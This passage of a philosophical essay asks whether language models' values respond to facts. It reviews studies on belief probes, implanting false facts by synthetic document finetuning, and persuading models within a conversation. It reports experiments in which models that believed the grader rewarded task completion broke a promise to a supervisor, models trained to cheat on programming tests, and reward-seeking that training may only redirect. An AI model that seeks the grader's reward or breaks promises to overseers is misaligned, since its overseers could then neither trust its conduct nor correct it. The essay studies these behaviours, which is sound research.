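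Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives reasons to think that ethics and intelligence are more closely connected than this separation implies. By nine months, infants can work out people's goals from their actions. In their second year, they help strangers with tasks without encouragement or reward. At three or four, they resist rules they consider harmful or unfair, even when an authority figure sets them. Railton argues that children learn all this with the same general abilities they use to learn language and to predict how objects behave. They start out curious and trusting of their senses and other people, and experience then corrects that trust. He suggests that machines could learn in a similar way, by working alongside people. If ethical sensitivity developed as part of their general intelligence, it would be difficult to remove without damaging the rest.

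Part of Railton's evidence comes from polls of his own students about runaway trolleys. Most say you should wave five workers off the track, even if a sixth sees the wave, steps onto the track and is killed. But 60 to 70% say you shouldn't beckon a man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley. When Railton asks whether they would trust a roommate who had done either of these things, their trust mostly stays the same if the roommate waved but drops if the roommate beckoned. He concludes that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it, which draws on everything they have learned about people.

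Railton calls the polls only suggestive. They make it plausible that moral judgement relies on a world model, but it doesn't follow that anyone with a good enough model will make the same judgements, since a swindler also needs to know what makes people trust a roommate. Railton grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but replies that they exploit a community that shares knowledge, and that building and sustaining such a community takes people who cooperate. That may be true of human beings, who can't learn much alone, but a machine that could run thousands of copies of itself might have all the partners it needed.

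Railton also hopes that superintelligent machines would see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". A machine that cooperated for this reason would have a derived attitude to people, and it might stop cooperating once they were no longer useful, just as the robot stopped going left. Railton wants machines to give people's goals weight for their own sake. But learning to predict what people want doesn't make a machine give their goals that weight. As in his account of human feelings, the learner already needs a standard for which outcomes are bad.

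*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes people from machines more sharply than Railton does. It holds that human values grow out of experience, while developers specify an AI's values and build them in as constraints, and calls this difference fundamental. Its account of AI values fits the robot at the fork, but is less accurate for a robot that estimates its reward function by watching a person, or for a network whose values built up over millions of games.

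*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions the division between intelligence and values. It argues that to act intelligently, a system has to pick out what is relevant, which means selecting the features that were connected with something of value in the past. If that is right, values help to determine what goes into a world model, and engineers couldn't replace an intelligent machine's goal just by changing a score. They might have to retrain its attention as well. This is compatible with a weaker version of Bostrom's claim, because a machine that cared only about paperclips could learn to notice the wire needed to make them.

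## Whether the values of language models move with the facts

Engineers gave the robot at the fork one component for predicting outcomes and another for scoring them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a single network trained on text, without separate components for these tasks. If it has anything like beliefs or attitudes, both have to come from the same set of numbers.

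### How engineers train a language model

As Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) that might come next. It converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write something, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

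In pre-training, the model is given the beginning of a real passage, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the actual next token more probable in future. In fine-tuning, which comes next, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores the results.

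Neither pre-training nor fine-tuning treats facts and values differently. Pre-training makes "pain" more probable after "experiments suggest that lobsters feel" in the same way that it makes "cruel" more probable after "boiling lobsters alive is". Fine-tuning can favour an answer for being accurate or for being kind, and it adjusts the same parameters in both cases.

Tracking other people's attitudes also helps a model predict text. A model can better continue a story about Mara if it tracks what she believes about lobsters and how she feels about boiling them. It could do this without any view of its own, much as a novelist can write convincing dialogue for a sadist. So a chatbot's statement "I disapprove of boiling lobsters" is weak evidence that anything in the chatbot disapproves.

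### Whether models have beliefs and attitudes

Some people conclude that models have neither. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences of words. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. Similarly, a system that represents where New Orleans is will better predict text about the city.

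Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a chatbot that produces "boiling lobsters is wrong" has neither stated a belief nor expressed disapproval. It might still have internal states that guide its output and resemble beliefs in other ways.

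The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman attribute beliefs and desires more readily. They think a system has beliefs and desires if and only if these are part of the best theory of its behaviour, much as geologists accept that tectonic plates exist because plates are part of the best explanation of the geological data. The network doesn't have to store them in any particular form. Goldstein and Lederman also assign beliefs and desires to the agent in a particular conversation and not to the model as a whole, so one model could give rise to an agent that objects to boiling lobsters in one conversation and an agent that doesn't in another.

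Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise ties these states to individual conversations, but calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. His terms let us discuss what changes a model's behaviour without first settling whether its beliefs are real. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to models than about attributing beliefs and desires, which it describes as less demanding.

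Herrmann and Levinstein want evidence from inside the network. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can inspect every number in a model's calculations, which they can't do with a brain. They can train a separate program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers alone whether the sentence the model is processing is true.

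A successful probe wouldn't be enough to show that a model has a belief-like representation, because the probe might have picked up on something that merely accompanies truth. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four standards for such a representation, which it can meet to varying degrees. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes them roughly as follows: the representations should be true where we would expect the system to be right (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), occur across different subjects (uniformity) and help produce the output (use).

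Most of these standards could apply to attitudes too. If a model had a standing disapproval of causing pain, we would expect it to affect the model's output, whether the animal was a mouse or a lobster. The exception is accuracy, because non-cognitivists hold that disapproval is neither accurate nor inaccurate. But failing the accuracy standard isn't enough to show that a state inside a network is an attitude rather than a belief, since a mistaken factual belief fails it too.

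Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models meet important conditions for having internal representations, and separately examine whether models have dispositions to act. Separating the two seems right, since a system could represent the fact that lobsters feel pain and still have no tendency to spare them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like these to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Experiments on models therefore probably won't end the disputes, but can still show what a model's behaviour depends on.

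### Stable preferences

In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices. Such a function gives every outcome a number, and the model usually prefers the outcome with the higher number. The choices of larger models fitted a utility function better, and the researchers concluded that these models have values in a meaningful sense.

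Critics doubt that the preferences are stable enough for this. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite research in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. They also cite research in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those their choices revealed.

Evidence is mixed on how consistently language models answer. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three tended to favour exploration and growth over kindness and connection, and about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the team reversed the order of the options. By contrast, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked two models to predict which emoji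 went with a message, and over half the questions got inconsistent answers across five identical runs.

Zhang and colleagues think that models have values anyway. They gave 106 models 150,000 queries each and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people. They concluded that models as a group have a narrower and more uniform set of values than any human population. Each model's answers varied around a centre from one run to the next. This is fairly good evidence that something in the models is stable, though a stable tendency to give the answers that developers reward would produce the same pattern.

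Mara's case also calls for more than this kind of stability. An attitude should survive irrelevant changes, such as putting the options in a different order, and respond to relevant ones, such as news about pain. A model that condemned boiling lobsters however the question was phrased, and still condemned it after learning that lobsters feel nothing, would score well on consistency. A utility function wouldn't reveal the problem, because it gives each outcome a number without recording which beliefs the number depends on. To find that out, researchers have to change a belief and see whether the number changes.

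### Implanting a fact

A model may produce text that fits a new fact in its prompt without treating the fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, the obvious way to change a model's belief, with other methods, including synthetic document finetuning. In this procedure, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that take some false claim for granted, and researchers train another model on them. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

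The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They also told the model that its training had included something false, told it to answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

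Claims in a prompt affected the tasks but often failed under this pressure, while most claims implanted with documents held up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a hybrid method that trains a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. The method worked better than just stating the fact, but models abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily in an argument than they did beliefs from synthetic documents.

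Even documents didn't always produce something like ordinary belief. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the correct inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A standard probe classified most implanted claims as true, but a probe designed to detect them could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge, though not the most plausible ones.

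The cake experiment resembles a simple change in a derived attitude. A reasoning model with the same implant mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice and still concluded that 450°F was best. "Best" is an evaluative word, but the model seems to have applied an existing standard to a new belief about ovens, as Mara applied hers when she learned what chilling does to lobsters. Nothing suggests that the training changed what the model counts as a good cake. Someone who thinks models have no standards can say that the training only changed which numbers appear in text about cakes. That explanation is less convincing for the bakery's budget, because the model had to connect the temperature with wear on the ovens.

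It is less clear whether the documents worked as evidence. Training adjusts the parameters whether or not a document is convincing, so it looks more like one of the drugs in the argument for the mere-attitude reading. But the absurd claims were harder to implant than the plausible ones, so the result depended partly on what the model already represented. Slocum and colleagues worked only with factual claims, though they point out that some uses would require implanting normative beliefs. An experimenter could in principle implant "lobsters feel pain" in one copy of a model and "boiling lobsters is wrong" in another, and test whether either copy also acquired the other belief.

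### What the grader wants

A model that learns from a grader's scores might come to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used synthetic documents to make models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

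The experiments used checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training. Each experiment used two copies of a checkpoint. One copy learned from documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned from documents stating the reverse.

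Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is close to Stevenson's chess test. The two copies of the late checkpoint had the same history until they read the documents, so they presumably had the same wants and differed only in what they believed about the grader and the leadership. If so, the beliefs caused the difference of 78 percentage points. For the early checkpoint, the same change of belief made a difference of only 16 points, which suggests that the two checkpoints wanted different things.

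The beliefs had to be about both parties because, in an earlier version of the experiment that covered only one, the model inferred the other party's view. The team had trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law requires a certain style of code. The model adopted the style, and its written reasoning showed that it had inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law. The new fact had changed a derived attitude through a belief that nobody had meant to implant. Someone who saw only the code would have concluded that the model wanted to obey the EU.

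The same trend appeared in matters of style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the checkpoints' choices favoured the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, or between either group and EU law. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In one, the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on coding style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it, while in the other it rose only from 2 to 15.

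Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations of the trend in coding style, including that the late checkpoint had the same wants as the early one and simply remembered the documents better, and found none of them adequate. A greater worry is that the documents may have changed more than beliefs. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set than before reading any, and the team suspects that so many documents about honesty had made honesty more prominent. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

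If we accept the results, two copies of one checkpoint behaved differently because they had different beliefs, while sharing the same standing aim. The change between checkpoints looks more like a change of attitude, but high scores caused it, not evidence. It isn't clear whether the new attitude is basic, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

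They also see a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a model's values. Suppose developers catch a reward-seeking model breaking promises and train it to stop. It might learn only that the grader now rewards keeping promises. Its conduct would improve because of this belief, and would get worse again if the belief changed. The company that gives in to its workers because it fears a strike is in a similar position.

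### Changing a model's answers within a conversation

A language model's answers can change without retraining. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long exchange or a lot of reading. Some questions were moral dilemmas, and others were requests that one model would accept and another refuse. After ten rounds of debate with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its answer to 54.7% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer to 24.9%.

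The team also had one model try to persuade another with a particular technique. The results for GPT-5 were as follows.

| Technique | Stated answers that changed | Average movement on a 100-point scale of agreement | Choices of action that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 | 43.3% |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 | 41.7% |
| Prominent people's views | 64.4% | 31.4 | 41.1% |
| Social norms | 62.9% | 32.7 | 43.9% |
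| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 | 40.0% |

If GPT-5 had been responding mainly to evidence, information should have had a clearly larger effect than the other techniques. It changed the most answers, but by a small margin, and appeals to values shifted the ratings more. The techniques hardly differed in their effect on what the model chose to do. These results fit the suspicion that the model was mostly yielding to pressure, but they aren't decisive. Moral dilemmas may be hard for reasons other than missing facts, in which case we wouldn't expect information to have a larger effect.

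The political questions came from 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The models read up to 80,000 words associated with conservative or progressive figures, without being told to change their minds. After reading, Grok 4, from the company xAI, changed 27.2% of its stated positions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models instead looked for material themselves, Grok 4 changed 10.8% and GPT-5 only 1.7%. The 1.7% rate suggests that GPT-5's political answers don't vary much when the questions are repeated, and so that the supplied reading had an effect.

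Political writing mixes facts with exhortation, so the reading could have worked through either. The models may also have continued in the spirit of the text in front of them, as they learned to do in pre-training. Geng and colleagues measured only answers and choices of action, and left internal states for later work. Answers and actions sometimes changed at different rates. In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40% of its actions but a considerably smaller share of its stated answers.

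Whether any attitude changed depends partly on what we think has the attitudes. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, and a new conversation starts from the old position. If attitudes belong to the agent in a conversation, as Goldstein and Lederman think, then that agent may have changed its mind as thoroughly as Mara did, although the agent lasts only as long as the conversation. If they belong to the trained model, it is more natural to say that the model already had a tendency to agree with whoever was arguing, and that the argument triggered this tendency.

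A relevant fact might also change a model's answers without changing its conduct. Suppose a model learned that the target of its attack was a real person, agreed that the attack would do harm, and continued the attack. We would suspect that it understood the fact but had no standing attitude strong enough for the fact to change what it did.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

Freedman and Toni looked for a milder gap between models' words and their conduct. They had models choose between two imaginary drugs, each with a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking it. Other versions involved policies and software. From each model's choices on 400 problems, they estimated how much weight it gave to every attribute, using the formula

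log-odds of choosing A = constant + the sum, over attributes, of weight × (A's rating − B's rating).

The estimated weights predicted choices on 100 new problems with 80.4% accuracy. They work rather like Blackburn's function *S*, with the ratings as its input. If a drug's safety rating rises from low to high and the model switches to that drug, it is applying an existing priority to a new fact, and no basic attitude has to change.

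The models were worse at identifying which attribute had most influenced their choices. The attribute they named matched the one with the most influence in the formula only about 61% of the time. This is a weak result, because a model that named any attribute favouring its chosen drug would often be right by luck. But the answers weren't arbitrary. When the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry, the models named packaging in well under 1% of cases.

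Freedman and Toni describe the models as having "superficial belief", meaning stable priorities that the models can report only imperfectly. Priorities sound more like attitudes than beliefs, but the two are hard to tell apart in this experiment. A model that gives safety a large weight might want safe drugs, or it might predict that safe drugs do most for patients, since the prompt asked for the drug with the best outcome after five years. The researchers could test this by telling the model that unsafe drugs do no lasting harm and seeing whether the weight falls.

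People are often poor at explaining their choices too, as the students who condemned Julie and Mark discovered. But models and people don't seem to find the same arguments convincing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections, and award a mark to any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the mark. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

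The models did only slightly better than chance. They scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Long replies with links to sources did well with both people and models. People were more easily persuaded by replies that introduced something new, whereas replies that stayed close to the wording of the post did better with the models. The models also gave less weight than people did to appeals to emotion and more to signs of credibility.

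How well the models matched people did not differ measurably between posts defending a claim of fact, a claim of value or a policy. This is thin evidence that models handle facts and evaluations alike. If they handled the two quite differently, we might have expected them to match people better on one than on the other. But agreement was so low throughout that a difference would have been hard to detect, and about 97% of the replies, including those to claims of value, contained some argument or evidence.

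This experiment also provides little evidence about whether the models' own attitudes change. Each model was predicting whether someone else would be persuaded, and playing that person's part doesn't mean holding the opinion. When the researchers instead asked the models to judge as outside observers, all of the models predicted fewer changes of mind. The posts and replies were the same, so only the instructions can explain the shift.

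### Training with reasons

Teaching a model why some conduct is wrong may help it behave well in situations that nobody anticipated. Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on stories in which AIs behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

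For comparison, the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test. This improved the results on the test but not on separate audits. The model seems to have learned what to write in such cases, and its text may be all that changed. Training on advice had a wider effect, since the advice concerned other people's decisions but changed what the model did in its own. We would expect this if training had strengthened a general attitude, which the model then applied to the facts of each case.

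Højmark's results suggest that the model might instead have learned from the advice what conduct Anthropic rewards, and applied a desire for reward it already had. It also isn't certain that the reasons caused the improvement. Advice to other people differs from the test cases in its subject as well as in its explanations, and the stories also helped, even though a story can show good behaviour without explaining it.

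Results from other alignment training give some support to the worry about reward. As Højmark and colleagues report, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that their training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This evidence is preliminary, but it should make us hesitate to infer a change of values from good results on one test.

A further difficulty is that this kind of training may not count as giving a model reasons. When a document explains that deception is wrong because it harms the people deceived, training on it makes the model more likely to produce that explanation, but it would do the same for a terrible explanation. In this respect, the training is closer to a strict upbringing than to an argument. But children who learn their principles that way may still reason well with them later, and a model might too.

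An experimenter could test whether a language model's values move with the facts by training two copies of a model to object to boiling lobsters. The first copy would be trained on only the verdict, in thousands of variations, and the second would also be trained on the explanation that boiling causes pain. The experimenter would then implant in both copies the false belief that lobsters feel nothing. If only the second copy dropped its objection, that objection would have depended on the explanation. If both kept objecting, the second copy would have learned to repeat the explanation without basing its objection on it.
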